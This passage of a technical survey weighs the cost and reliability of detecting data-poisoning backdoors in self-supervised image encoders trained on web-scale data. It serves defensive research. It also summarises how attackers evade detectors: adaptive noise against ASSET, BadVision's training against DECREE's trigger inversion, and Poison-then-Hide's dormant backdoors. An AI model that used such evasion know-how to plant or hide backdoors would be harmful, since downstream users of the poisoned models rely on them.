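ASSET has somewhat lower recall than PatchSearch on patch attacks, but it flags fewer clean images and also detects CTRL attacks. Removing the images it flagged cut CTRL's attack success rate from 40.9% to 1.4% with BYOL, and from 30.7% to 1.7% with the masked autoencoder.

In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) got much worse results from ASSET when they compared it with their own detector. They found its training unstable and reported its best epoch, but with 1% of the images poisoned, it still flagged 25% to 48% of the clean images for four of the five attacks. Some of these attackers controlled the encoder's training as well as its data, which makes the backdoor harder to spot, and Hou and colleagues may have set the threshold differently. Still, the false positive rates in the table may not carry over to other data.

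An attacker who knows about ASSET can also add faint noise to the poisons to lower their loss. In tests on labelled CIFAR-10 images, this reduced ASSET's recall to 36% for one attack when the attacker knew the network designs and had the base set and the suspect data. When the attacker had to guess the designs, recall stayed above 83%.

### From 50,000 images to a billion

Pan and colleagues report one timing, for a supervised test on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, training the detection model took 1,800 seconds and detection took another 1,800.

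In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 5% report execution time. When they ran some of the defences themselves, three didn't finish within ten hours. Some runs on the full ImageNet, which has just over a million images, failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

ASSET takes 3,600 seconds to process 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. If its time grows in proportion to the number of images, a billion would take 72 million seconds, or 20,000 GPU-hours. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and an image 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many pixels. If time also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a billion of these larger images would take 980,000 GPU-hours, including 490,000 for the detection model.

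This estimate is probably far too high. Networks for large photos usually shrink them in their first layers, so the computation grows more slowly than the number of pixels, and the card dates from 2018. We can also estimate the GPU time from the number of operations. ViT-Small has about 22 million parameters and needs roughly 9.4 billion operations per image, by the same method that gave 35 billion for ViT-B. A training step takes about three times as much computation as running the network. In each epoch, ASSET needs at most two training steps (one with a base image) and two runs of the detection model for each suspect image, equivalent to eight runs. Ten epochs, the number Hou and colleagues used, would take the equivalent of 80 runs, or 7.5 × 10¹¹ operations per image. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a billion images would take about 2,100 GPU-hours.

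The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, and only a timed run on millions of full-size photos would narrow the gap. At the lower estimate, ASSET would be cheaper than PatchSearch.

### Could the defender train on a sample?

Once trained, the scoring network runs only once per image. A pass of ViT-Small over a billion images would take about 26 GPU-hours (9.4/35 × 97). One possible shortcut is therefore to train the network on a million images and then apply it to all of them.

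The sample has to contain poisons. With 650 poisons in a billion images, a random sample of a million would contain 0.65 on average, and about half of these samples would contain none. Pan and colleagues tried no fewer than 25 poisons, in the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. To contain 25 on average, a sample would need 38 million images (25/650 of the total). By the lower estimate, training on that many would still take only about 80 GPU-hours.

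But a larger random sample doesn't raise the proportion of poisons. At one poison per million images, about one in 3,900 batches of 256 contains a poison. In the others, the inner loop can select only clean images, and it will pick the oddest ones, perhaps a page of sheet music or an X-ray. The scoring network then learns to give those a high loss. The occasional batch with a poison would hardly change what it learns.

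The lowest poison rate in the tests of ASSET was 0.05%, at which a batch of 256 images contains a poison about one time in eight. ASSET worked at that rate, missing none of the 25 poisons for one attack and four for another, so it can cope with many batches that have no poisons. But those tests used labelled data, and the lowest rate in the self-supervised tests was 0.5%. A rate of one poison per million images is 500 times lower than the lowest rate in any of the tests.

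Grouping similar images before scoring them might help. If all 650 poisons are Rottweiler photos, an ordinary trusted encoder would place them near other Rottweilers, even if it had never learned the trigger. In a group of 100,000 similar images, they would make up 0.65%, between the 0.5% for patches and the 1% for CTRL in the ImageNet-100 tests. Training a separate scoring network for each of 10,000 such groups would take about as much total computation as training one network on everything. Unlike PatchSearch, this method could use the clusters from curation, because it only needs the target category to stay together. Each group would need its own base set, and nobody appears to have tried the method.

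### What is a clean base set for the web?

The base set determines whether ASSET works at all. Pan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with labelled images, 5% of them poisoned with a patch. The size of the base set hardly mattered, since ten images gave 98.2% recall and 1,000 gave 99.5%. Its contents mattered much more:

| Base set | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean images from CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 0.55% |
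| Images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection | 98.6% | 0.81% |
| Images from STL-10, with similar objects from another source | 87.3% | 3.21% |
| Photos of traffic signs | 0% | 100% |

With traffic signs as the base set, ASSET flagged every clean image and no poisons, because the signs had so little in common with the suspect images. Poisons hidden in the base set also reduced recall. One poison among 1,000 images lowered it to 85.4%, five to 78.7%, and ten to 0.16%.

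Avoiding poisons is the easier part with a billion web images. If one image in a million is a poison, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including one. The defender wouldn't have to inspect the sample unless the attacker knew which images would be drawn.

Making the base set representative is harder. Suppose one web image in 10,000 is a scan of sheet music. A billion images would include 100,000 such scans, but a random base set of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of including none. The lowering step would then use no sheet music, so ASSET could treat the scans as poisons. A base set of a million would include about 100 scans, but also one poison on average.

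A large enough random base set would contain poisons at the same rate as the suspect data, so the two training steps would cancel out for poisons as well. A defender can't use random sampling alone to distinguish 650 poisons from 650 harmless images of some equally rare kind, and so needs outside evidence that the base images are clean. At one second per image, people could check a million images in about 280 hours, but they would miss a trigger like CTRL's. An old, carefully made collection such as ImageNet is more trustworthy but less like the web, and the STL-10 result suggests that even a modest mismatch lowers recall and raises the false positive rate.

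Newer detectors still need clean images. *SCR* (2026) describes one that reconstructs each image's embedding from clean reference images and looks for consistent differences. Its average recall was above 99.5% and its false positive rate below 2% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but it screens images class by class, and the paper leaves reducing the number of clean references to future work. Software can also select the clean images. Meta-Sift, which was built to pick out a clean subset, was the only defence tested by Abad and colleagues that both stopped the attacks and preserved accuracy on the full ImageNet, but those tests used labelled images.

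### Redrawing each image from its embedding

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an image with a picture that a program draws from the image's embedding alone. Suppose a cat photo contains the trigger, and the encoder gives it the embedding of a banana. The program should then draw a banana, which doesn't match the photo.

The program is Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model that normally turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Chen and colleagues replace the description with the suspect encoder's embedding and retrain a few of the model's layers to use it, on photos from the 900 ImageNet classes that aren't in ImageNet-100. To score an image, DEFUSE computes its embedding with the suspect encoder, generates a picture from that embedding and compares the DINOv2 embeddings of the two pictures. It flags the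 image if their similarity is below 0.1.

DEFUSE compares pictures by their meaning because an embedding doesn't store enough detail to recover the pixels. Two pictures of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel.

Across seven attacks, DEFUSE's recall ranged from 75.5% for CTRL to 98.0% for an attack on CLIP, an encoder trained with captions. Its precision ranged from 77.0% to 92.3%. Detectors that did no better than chance had a precision near 50%, so about half of the images in this test carried the trigger. That would mean DEFUSE flagged roughly 8% to 23% of the clean images. In another test, 1% of the data was poisoned and each detector could remove at most 10% of the data. DEFUSE found only 43.8% of the images poisoned with the coloured square, and the attack success rate fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%. Adding a classifier like PatchSearch's, trained with 10,000 clean images, raised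 recall to 99.8% and reduced the attack success rate to 0.1%.

DEFUSE has two advantages for web data. Adding up to 30,000 poisons to the photos used for retraining, about 3.3% of the total, did little harm. The version trained on ImageNet photos also worked on chest X-rays, skin lesions and aerial photos, with recall between 80% and 97%, although it flagged 17% of the clean X-rays. Clean images with crowds, several objects or a lot of text are common on the web and tend to get low similarity scores.

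Chen and colleagues don't report the time per image, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Stable Diffusion XL's denoising network has about 2.6 billion parameters. At the 512-pixel size the researchers used for training, most of these are in layers that work on a grid of 16 by 16 positions. The calculation used for ViT-B then gives about 2 × 2.6 billion × 256, or 1.3 × 10¹², operations per step. Chen and colleagues found 20 steps were enough, which makes 2.7 × 10¹³ operations per image, the same as 760 runs of a ViT-B. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a billion images would take about 74,000 GPU-hours, or 111,000 with their default of 30 steps.

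A defender could redraw only a sample of the images to find examples for the classifier. To include ten of the 650 poisons, the sample would need about 15 million images, which would take around 1,100 GPU-hours to redraw. But if even 10% of the clean images scored as badly as the poisons, the examples would be ten poisons mixed with 1.5 million clean images, and the classifier would learn nothing useful from them.

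### Cheaper ways to compare an image with its embedding

DeDe, the detector by Hou and colleagues, also redraws images but uses a much smaller network. During training, the network is given the embedding and a random 10% of the image, and it fills in the rest. During testing, it is given the embedding and only about 1% of the image, so it has to rely more on the embedding. DeDe flags an image if its pixel error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training. The training images can come from another dataset or include a few poisons, so DeDe avoids the base set problem.

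On 10,000 images with 1% poisoned, recall ranged from 84% to 100% and the false positive rate from 0% to 19.4%. Training on 50,000 small images for 200 epochs took 71.5 minutes on an RTX 4090, or 0.43 milliseconds per image per epoch. If scoring an image takes no longer than training on it once, scoring a billion small images would take at most 119 GPU-hours. Hou and colleagues say training on 224-pixel images took only slightly longer. Using a ViT-B as the suspect encoder would add about 100 GPU-hours.

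DeDe may not work on full-size photos. When Chen and colleagues ran it on 224-pixel images with 1% poisoned, it found between 9% and 16% of the poisons while removing up to 10% of the data, little better than picking at random. They attribute this to blurry reconstructions and the use of pixel errors. But Hou and colleagues report perfect detection of one attack on CLIP at the same image size, so the results may depend heavily on the settings.

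*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with DEFUSE, avoids drawing pictures. It runs each image through the suspect encoder and two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. A small network learns from clean images which combinations of embeddings belong together and gives a poor score to combinations that don't. On seven attacks against encoders trained without captions, the average AUC was 0.94. The AUC is the chance that a random triggered image is scored as more suspicious than a random clean one.

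With three ViT-B encoders, this takes three passes, and the small network adds about 6% of a pass. A billion images would take roughly 300 GPU-hours, or less if the developers still had the DINOv2 embeddings from curation. All of these methods also need to train a detection model, which the estimates below leave out.

| Detector | GPU-hours for a billion full-size images (estimate) |
|---|---|
| ASSET, trained on every image | 2,100 from the operations, 490,000 from the measured time |
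| ASSET, trained on 38 million images | about 110 |
| DEFUSE, 20 steps | 74,000 |
| DeDe | 200 to 300 |
| Comparison with two public encoders | 300 |

The low-compute comparison depends on the public encoders being clean. In a test with four encoders, where the method also tried to repair suspect embeddings, the attack still succeeded 70.3% of the time when the attacker had backdoored both DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Backdooring both on purpose would be hard, but public encoders also learn from web images, and the same poisoned images could end up in several training sets.

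### Poisons that look right

DEFUSE, DeDe and the comparison with public encoders all look for a mismatch between what an image shows and what its embedding represents. Once the backdoor works, a cat photo with the trigger has this mismatch. But the poisons in the attacks by Saha and colleagues are Rottweiler photos with the trigger. Their embeddings should be close to those of other Rottweilers, so DEFUSE would generate a Rottweiler and the public encoders would also place the photos near other Rottweilers. These detectors may therefore be better at catching triggered images sent to a finished encoder than at finding the poisons that created the backdoor.

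The main tests don't settle this, because they used triggered test photos. DEFUSE's low recall in the test with 1% poisoned data fits the explanation, but the limit on how many images it could remove might also have caused it. Some attacks may still be detectable. Hou and colleagues found that CTRL's triggered images had embeddings far from those of all normal images, and the same could be true of its poisons. ASSET doesn't depend on a mismatch, since it compares the suspect images with a clean base set, which lacks the trigger whether the poisoned image shows a Rottweiler or a cat.

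## Can trigger inversion avoid searching the images at all?

PatchSearch and ASSET look for poisons among the training images, while trigger inversion examines the trained encoder. If the encoder has a backdoor, some pattern activates it, and an optimisation program can try to reconstruct that pattern without using any poisoned images. An encoder has the same number of parameters whether it was trained on 100,000 images or a billion, so the dataset's size shouldn't affect how much compute the search needs.

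### How DECREE reconstructs a trigger

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, the first detector of this kind for encoders. It relies on the fact that a trigger makes pictures' embeddings much more similar in a backdoored encoder than in a clean one. When a trigger was pasted on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 pictures, the average cosine similarity between their embeddings rose from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one, which gave pictures of completely different things almost the same embedding.

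DECREE starts with a random pattern t and a mask m. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the pixel the pattern replaces. Stamping the pattern on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt.

(Feng and colleagues write the mask the other way round in this formula, but their next step only makes sense if m is the replaced part.) DECREE then looks for the smallest mask that still gives all the stamped images nearly the same embedding:

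minimise ‖m‖₁, subject to (1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)) > 0.99.

Here E(x′) is the embedding of a stamped image, N is the number of images in a batch, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. The constraint averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of images in the batch. At each step, DECREE calculates how changing each pixel of the mask and pattern would affect the result, then adjusts those pixels slightly, leaving the encoder unchanged.

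A large enough mask always works, because replacing every pixel makes all the images identical, so only a small mask is evidence of a backdoor. DECREE divides the mask's size, ‖m‖₁, by the largest norm an input image can have and classifies the encoder as backdoored if the ratio is below 0.1. For colour images 32 pixels wide, the largest norm is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. In one test the recovered mask had a norm of 114, a ratio of 0.037. The real trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the picture, but the encoder had learned only part of it.

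### Which backdoors it finds

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 ResNet encoders, 111 of them clean and 333 backdoored. Some were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and others came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. DECREE detected 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. It took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder for the smaller ResNets on CIFAR-10 images.

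DECREE normally used 1,000 images, but the ratio for backdoored encoders was almost the same with only 50. The images didn't have to come from the training data either. It still separated clean from backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders when it used STL-10 images, and all the CLIP tests used outside images because CLIP's training data isn't public.

These results are weaker evidence about web poisoning than they appear. For 297 of the 333 backdoored encoders, the researchers used BadEncoder, which implants a backdoor by retraining a finished encoder. Of those, they kept only the ones with an attack success rate of at least 99%. An attacker who can only put pictures on the web has much less control.

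When Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on CTRL and the coloured-square attack by Saha and colleagues, it missed both, with ratios of about 0.23. They attribute the misses to the square attack succeeding less than 10% of the time in their test and to CTRL's trigger covering the whole image. DECREE caught a third data-poisoning attack, CorruptEncoder, with a ratio of about 0.08.

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for the misses. In both attacks, the trigger appears only on images of the target category, so pasting it on other images doesn't reliably give them similar embeddings. If an attack works only a third of the time, a small mask may never produce the average similarity of 0.99 that DECREE requires.

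### The cost of scanning a model

Each step of the search runs a batch of images through the encoder and calculates the effect of changing each pixel. If we count this as three ordinary runs, as for a training step, the total is

3 × steps × batch size × operations per image.

The number of training images doesn't appear in the formula. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) used 400 steps when they reproduced DECREE in *Poison-then-Hide*. With batches of 128 images, the search would need 3 × 400 × 128 = 153,600 runs. For a ViT-B, this comes to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 54 seconds on the GPU assumed earlier. The largest DINOv3 encoder has 78 times as many parameters and would take about 1.2 hours.

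PatchSearch took about eight times as long as calculated. By the same factor, inversion would take 7 minutes for the ViT-B and 9 hours for the DINOv3 encoder. Larger encoders might also need more steps, but even ten times as many would take less compute than the 97 GPU-hours needed for a single ViT-B pass over a billion images.

### Searching one category at a time

Zheng and colleagues built SSL-Cleanse to detect the two attacks that DECREE missed. It sorts a sample of images into clusters and, for each cluster, searches for a trigger that moves other images' embeddings towards it. It runs this search twice per cluster, once limiting the trigger's area to find patches, and once limiting the total change in pixel values to find faint patterns like CTRL's. If one cluster needs an unusually small trigger compared with the others, SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder as backdoored.

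In the ImageNet-100 tests, SSL-Cleanse caught 239 of 300 backdoored encoders (80%) but also flagged 46 of 300 clean ones (15%). It took about 20 minutes with 10% of the training images, on a machine with two RTX 3090 cards.

The running time depends on the number of clusters, and a web collection needs many more than the 100 that SSL-Cleanse found in ImageNet-100. If the time grows in proportion, 10,000 clusters would take 100 × 20 minutes on two GPUs, or 67 GPU-hours, for a ResNet-18. A ViT-B needs about ten times as much computation, which raises the estimate to 670 GPU-hours. With the 7.9 million clusters that PatchSearch would need, it would be more than 500,000 GPU-hours.

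More clusters also mean more false alarms. Suppose each group of 100 clusters has an independent 15% chance of containing a suspicious trigger by accident. With 10,000 clusters, the chance that a clean encoder passes is 0.85¹⁰⁰, or less than one in ten million. The defender would have to set a much stricter threshold for flagging triggers, and would then miss more of the weak backdoors.

UNICORN makes a broader assumption about the trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, point out that a change to every pixel can be a small change in some other representation of the picture. (CTRL's trigger, for example, changes only a few frequencies.) UNICORN therefore trains one network, P, to convert the picture into another representation and a second network, Q, to convert it back. The stamped image is

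x′ = Q((1 − m)P(x) + mt).

The mask can cover at most about 10% of the new representation, and the stamped image must resemble the original. The search is also designed to find a trigger that determines the prediction whatever else the picture contains. Across eight attacks on labelled classifiers, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average. For one trigger that slightly warps the image, the rate was 99.95%, compared with 61.9% for Neural Cleanse, an older method that looks for a small patch.

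UNICORN has to search each target class separately. For encoders, which have no classes, Wang and colleagues gave it a reference image for each of three targets. They tested it only against BadEncoder with a white square as the trigger, so UNICORN's main advantage remains untested on encoders. Abad and colleagues found that UNICORN and two other detectors missed successful Narcissus attacks on classifiers trained on labelled images. Like the Rottweiler photos, Narcissus poisons keep their correct labels.

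| Detector | Assumption about the trigger | Searches needed | Results on self-supervised encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Covers a small area and makes all images similar | One per encoder | Caught 330 of 333, but missed the coloured square and CTRL |
| SSL-Cleanse | Covers a small area or changes pixel values very little | Two per cluster | Caught 80% on ImageNet-100 and flagged 15% of clean encoders |
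| UNICORN | Is small in some learned representation | One per target category | Recovered a white square for three targets on CIFAR-10 |

Triggers that differ from image to image would be even harder to reconstruct, but they may also be harder to plant. Feng and colleagues adapted two such attacks, WaNet (the warping attack) and one other, to self-supervised encoders. Both succeeded about 10% of the time on a ten-class test, no better than chance. This was a small test of two attacks designed for labelled data, so it doesn't rule out a better attack.

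### Larger encoders and hidden backdoors

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tried inversion on larger encoders by running DECREE on CLIP's ViT-L and on EVA ViT-G/14, a masked autoencoder. DECREE detected the BadEncoder attack in both, with ratios below 0.1.

In the BadVision paper's own tests, DECREE failed to detect the BadVision attack, which uses faint noise over the whole image as its trigger. While implanting the backdoor, BadVision repeatedly searches for other noise that would make the embeddings similar, much as DECREE would, and trains the encoder to respond to that noise like a clean encoder. DECREE's ratios for the backdoored encoders were 0.220 for CLIP and 0.498 for EVA, close to those of the clean encoders, although the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

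Feng and colleagues had already tried a simpler way to evade DECREE, by making triggered images less similar to one another. This raised the ratio to 0.14 but lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 69.9%, a trade-off that BadVision avoids.

In Poison-then-Hide, the attack by Jin and colleagues, the attacker suppresses the backdoor before releasing the encoder, and the backdoor returns when a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with a ResNet-50. DECREE flagged none of the five encoders before or after fine-tuning.

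BadVision and Poison-then-Hide both require the attacker to change the encoder's parameters. They are a danger to people who download encoders, but someone who only posts pictures online can't carry out the hiding step.

The detector in *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does better on faint triggers but needs more information. It looks for a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 4/255 and makes unrelated images score higher for one class than for any other. It repeats the search for every candidate class and checks whether such a pattern is unusually easy to find for one of them. It judged 47 of 50 models correctly, using a ViT-B/16 and 1,000 outside images. It also flagged all five CLIP models that Jin and colleagues had backdoored.

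The 50 models were classifiers built on CLIP, which recognises classes by their names, and CLIP-Inspector needs a list of the possible targets. For an encoder trained without captions, the defender could try using cluster centres instead of names. The search takes 32 steps per class with 32 images each, so 10,000 clusters would need 3 × 10,000 × 32 × 32, or about 31 million runs, which would take only 3 GPU-hours on a ViT-B. It is not known whether this search would find a backdoor that works a third of the time.

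| Job | GPU-hours (estimate) |
|---|---|
| DECREE on a ViT-B | 0.015 |
| DECREE on the largest DINOv3 encoder | 1.2 |
| CLIP-Inspector's search for 10,000 clusters, ViT-B | 3 |
| SSL-Cleanse with 10,000 clusters, ViT-B | 670 (from the measured time on older cards) |
| One ViT-B pass over a billion images | 97 |
| ASSET on a billion images | 2,100 (from the operations) |
| PatchSearch on a billion images | 9,000 |

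All of these searches can also find patterns that nobody planted. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes an inversion method for the text encoders of models that combine images and text, and reports natural backdoor features in benign models. A common watermark in web images could therefore cause a false alarm, as it could with PatchSearch.

### From a trigger to a list of poisons

Trigger inversion requires a trained encoder. If it flags the encoder as backdoored, the defender has an approximate trigger but still doesn't know which images to remove before any retraining.

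One more pass over the dataset might find the poisoned images. The defender could paste the recovered trigger on ordinary images, train small classifiers to recognise it, as PatchSearch does in its last step, and run the classifiers on every image in the dataset. By the earlier estimate, this would take 25 GPU-hours for a billion images. Even with an hour or two added for the inversion, that is far less than PatchSearch or ASSET would need.

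There seems to be no published test of this follow-up on a self-supervised encoder. A major uncertainty is whether the recovered trigger would be accurate enough. PatchSearch trains its classifiers on pieces cut from real poisoned images, while DECREE often produces scattered pixels that only cluster near the trigger's true position. Feng and colleagues note that detecting a backdoored encoder doesn't require an exact copy of the trigger, but a classifier that must recognise the real trigger in a photo may well need one.

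The closest experiment used labelled CIFAR-10 images. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that reconstructs a faint pattern and subtracts it from every training image labelled as the target class. The method then removes any image that the classifier no longer recognises as that class. Across 18 attacks and two network designs, it found 83% to 100% of the poisons and wrongly removed 0% to 21% of the target class's clean images. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time.

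That test wouldn't work on the Rottweiler photos, because it depends on the poisons being mislabelled. If the defender collected all images whose embeddings are close to those of triggered images, many would be clean Rottweilers, so the search has to recognise the trigger itself.

Another option is to leave the poisons in the dataset and repair the encoder. SSL-Cleanse trains a copy of the encoder so that an image with the recovered trigger gets the same embedding as the original encoder gives that image without the trigger. On ImageNet-100, this took about 7 minutes. With the coloured square as the trigger and BYOL as the training method, it reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to 0.1%, while accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.2%.

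Such a repair may not last if users fine-tune the encoder. Jin and colleagues tried MARTINI, a classifier defence that also retrains the model on reconstructed triggers, against Poison-then-Hide. The attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. But Poison-then-Hide is designed to survive fine-tuning, so an ordinary web poisoning attack might not recover as well.

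## Does detection require training the encoder twice?

PatchSearch, ASSET and trigger inversion all examine an encoder that has already learned the backdoor. Finding the poisons doesn't fix this encoder, so a defender who follows the published methods deletes them and trains a second encoder. However, the first encoder can be much smaller than the second, and the second training run may be unnecessary if the search finds nothing.

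### What a second run costs

Siméoni and colleagues report that training the largest DINOv3 encoder for a million steps took 61,440 GPU-hours, or ten days on the 256 GPUs they used. The table compares this and two other training runs with the earlier estimates for the detectors. CAPI, from *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025), is a ViT-L encoder with about 300 million parameters.

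| Job | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the largest DINOv3 encoder | 61,440 (reported, H100) |
| Training the largest DINOv2 encoder | 22,016 (reported, A100) |
| Training CAPI | 5,763 (reported, A100) |
| PatchSearch on a billion images | 9,000 to 48,000 (estimate) |
| ASSET on a billion images | 2,100, or far more by the measured time (estimate) |
| DECREE on the largest DINOv3 encoder | 1.2 (estimate) |

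A second DINOv3 run would take more GPU time than even the cautious estimate for PatchSearch. DINOv3's developers could probably spare the GPU time, because they estimate 9 million GPU-hours for the whole project, and one more run would add 0.7%. Oquab and colleagues put the DINOv2 project at about 200,000 GPU-days, or 4.8 million GPU-hours, so repeating its largest run would add 0.5%. But a group that trains a single encoder from a published recipe would need twice as much GPU time.

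One way to avoid wasting a run is to train the full-size encoder first, search the data with it and retrain only if the search finds poisons. If the data are clean, the only extra computation is the search. But this works only if the search can reliably show whether the data are poisoned. PatchSearch removes images even from a clean dataset, so somebody would have to look at the top-ranked patches before starting another ten days of training. DECREE takes little computation but is unreliable here. When Chen and colleagues used it to flag individual images in their tests of DEFUSE, it found 0.1% of the images with the coloured square and 57% of those with CTRL's trigger.

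The alternative is to train a small detection model, remove the poisons and then train the full-size encoder once. Tejankar and colleagues trained their ViT-B on 126,000 images for 200 epochs (passes through the dataset), or 25.2 million images in all. This took about 16 hours on eight A100 processors, or about 128 GPU-hours. At the same speed, one epoch on a billion images would take about 5,100 GPU-hours.

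Counting operations gives a lower estimate. MoCo-v3 makes two variants of each image and runs a training step on each. Each step takes as much computation as three forward passes, so the two steps are equivalent to six. MoCo-v3 also puts each variant through a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which adds two passes and brings the total to eight per image. Eight ViT-B passes over a billion images take about 780 GPU-hours.

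By these estimates, training a ViT-B on a billion images for 200 epochs would take between 156,000 and a million GPU-hours, more than DINOv3 itself took. Large encoders train for far fewer epochs. DINOv3 trained for a million steps of 4,096 images each, or 4.1 billion images in total. A tenth of the steps used only ImageNet photos, which leaves 3.7 billion for everything else, so each of the 1.689 billion curated images came up about twice. Two epochs of the ViT-B would take 1,600 to 10,000 GPU-hours.

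Two epochs may be too few for an encoder to learn a trigger. In the ImageNet-100 tests, the encoder was trained on 650 poisoned images 200 times each, or 130,000 showings in total. Two epochs would give 1,300 showings. There seems to be no published test of whether an encoder can learn the backdoor from so few.

### Stopping the first run early

Tejankar and colleagues measured the attack at ten points while training a ResNet-18 with BYOL. These are some of the results, with the errors converted to attack success rates. The accuracy column comes from the Rottweiler run, and accuracy in the ambulance run was almost identical.

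| Epoch | Accuracy on normal photos | Attack success, Rottweiler | Attack success, ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 43.6% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| 60 | 53.1% | 63.5% | 5.7% |
| 80 | 58.3% | 36.1% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 21.0% |
| 200 | 66.4% | 38.9% | 18.1% |

They conclude that the detection model only has to train until the attack works about as well as it would on a finished model. But a defender can't measure that without knowing the trigger, and so has to choose the stopping point in advance. Stopping at epoch 60 would have saved 70% of the training and left a strong Rottweiler backdoor to find. The ambulance backdoor was still at 5.7%, well below the 14.2% at which PatchSearch's search failed with MoCo v2. Epoch 100 looks safer for both, with a saving of half. (The researchers report only the strength of the attack at these points, not how well a search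 would have worked.)

When the full run lasts only about two epochs, stopping early can also leave much of the data unseen. Siméoni and colleagues compared training datasets with short runs of 200,000 steps, a fifth of the full schedule. With the largest encoder, a run of that length would take about 12,300 GPU-hours but use only about 740 million images from outside the ImageNet batches, less than half of the curated collection. If 650 poisons were spread evenly through the data, the encoder would see about 280 of them, once each.

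DINOv3's developers kept the learning rate constant so that they could continue training for as long as the results improved. In a run like this, a developer could save a copy of the encoder halfway through and use it to search for poisons, without training a separate detection model. If the search found any, the developer would lose half a run, or about 31,000 GPU-hours, instead of a whole one.

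### Choosing an encoder that is easy to attack

The detection model can have a different design from the final encoder, and the way it learns seems to matter more than its size. Tejankar and colleagues got these results at a 0.5% poison rate:

| Detection model | Attack success rate | Poisons among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 42.0% | 99.5% |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 34.5% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 14.2% | 52.5% |

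The same small network gave the best result with BYOL and the worst with MoCo v2. Using fewer of the top-ranked patches didn't help with MoCo v2, since only 52% of the top five were poisons. When the search used the ViT-B instead, the retrained ResNet-18's attack success rate fell to 0.8%, compared with 0.7% for a clean ResNet-18.

A ResNet-18 needs about a tenth of the computation of a ViT-B, so one epoch of BYOL on a billion images would take roughly 78 GPU-hours, judging by the operation count. Even ten epochs would add little to a large training run. But a network that small might not learn a rare trigger when trained on a billion varied images, and the ImageNet-100 results can't rule that out.

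An imperfect search may still be good enough. Chen and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a ResNet-18 they had trained with SimSiam, another method that compares variants of an image. The search alone found 23.1% of the poisons, but adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised that share to 98.3%.

ASSET seems to depend less on its detection model. In one ImageNet-100 test by Pan and colleagues, it found 97.8% of the poisons even though the checkerboard trigger hardly worked on a masked autoencoder. The trigger made the model put 28 test photos in the target category, compared with 5 for a clean encoder. ASSET uses the detection model only in its inner loop, which is essential when poisons are rare. At a 20% poison rate, however, ASSET found 96.6% of the poisons in labelled CIFAR-10 images even without that loop.

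### Training on a sample

Training on a random sample reduces compute in proportion to its size, but the sample also contains fewer poisons. A 1% sample of a billion images has 10 million images and, on average, 6.5 of the 650 poisons.

If a sample of 10 million images contained 6.5 poisons, they would probably be too few to teach an encoder the backdoor. When Tejankar and colleagues searched for poisons with the ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, they missed about 8 of the 650, yet the encoder they trained on the remaining 125,000 or so images behaved almost like a clean one. The poisons in the 10-million-image sample would be about 100 times rarer than those 8.

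Some triggers need fewer poisons. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, the Narcissus attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with 25 poisons among 50,000 labelled images. But those labels linked the trigger directly to the target category, and self-supervised training has no labels.

A random 10% sample would contain about 65 poisons. Training on this sample for ten epochs would take about as much computation as one epoch on the full dataset. The encoder would see 65 poisons ten times each instead of 650 poisons once each. Both give about 650 exposures, so random sampling doesn't increase the total for the same computation.

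Choosing the sample by subject would work better if the defender could guess the target. Suppose all 650 poisons are Rottweiler photos, and a public encoder picks out 127,000 photos of dogs and similar animals, including all the poisons. The sample would have the same poison rate as ImageNet-100, and the defender could train a ViT-B on it for 200 epochs in about 128 GPU-hours. Covering all billion images this way would take 7,900 samples and about a million GPU-hours. The approach might suit a developer worried about a few particular categories, but it doesn't seem to have been tried.

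### Starting from a public encoder

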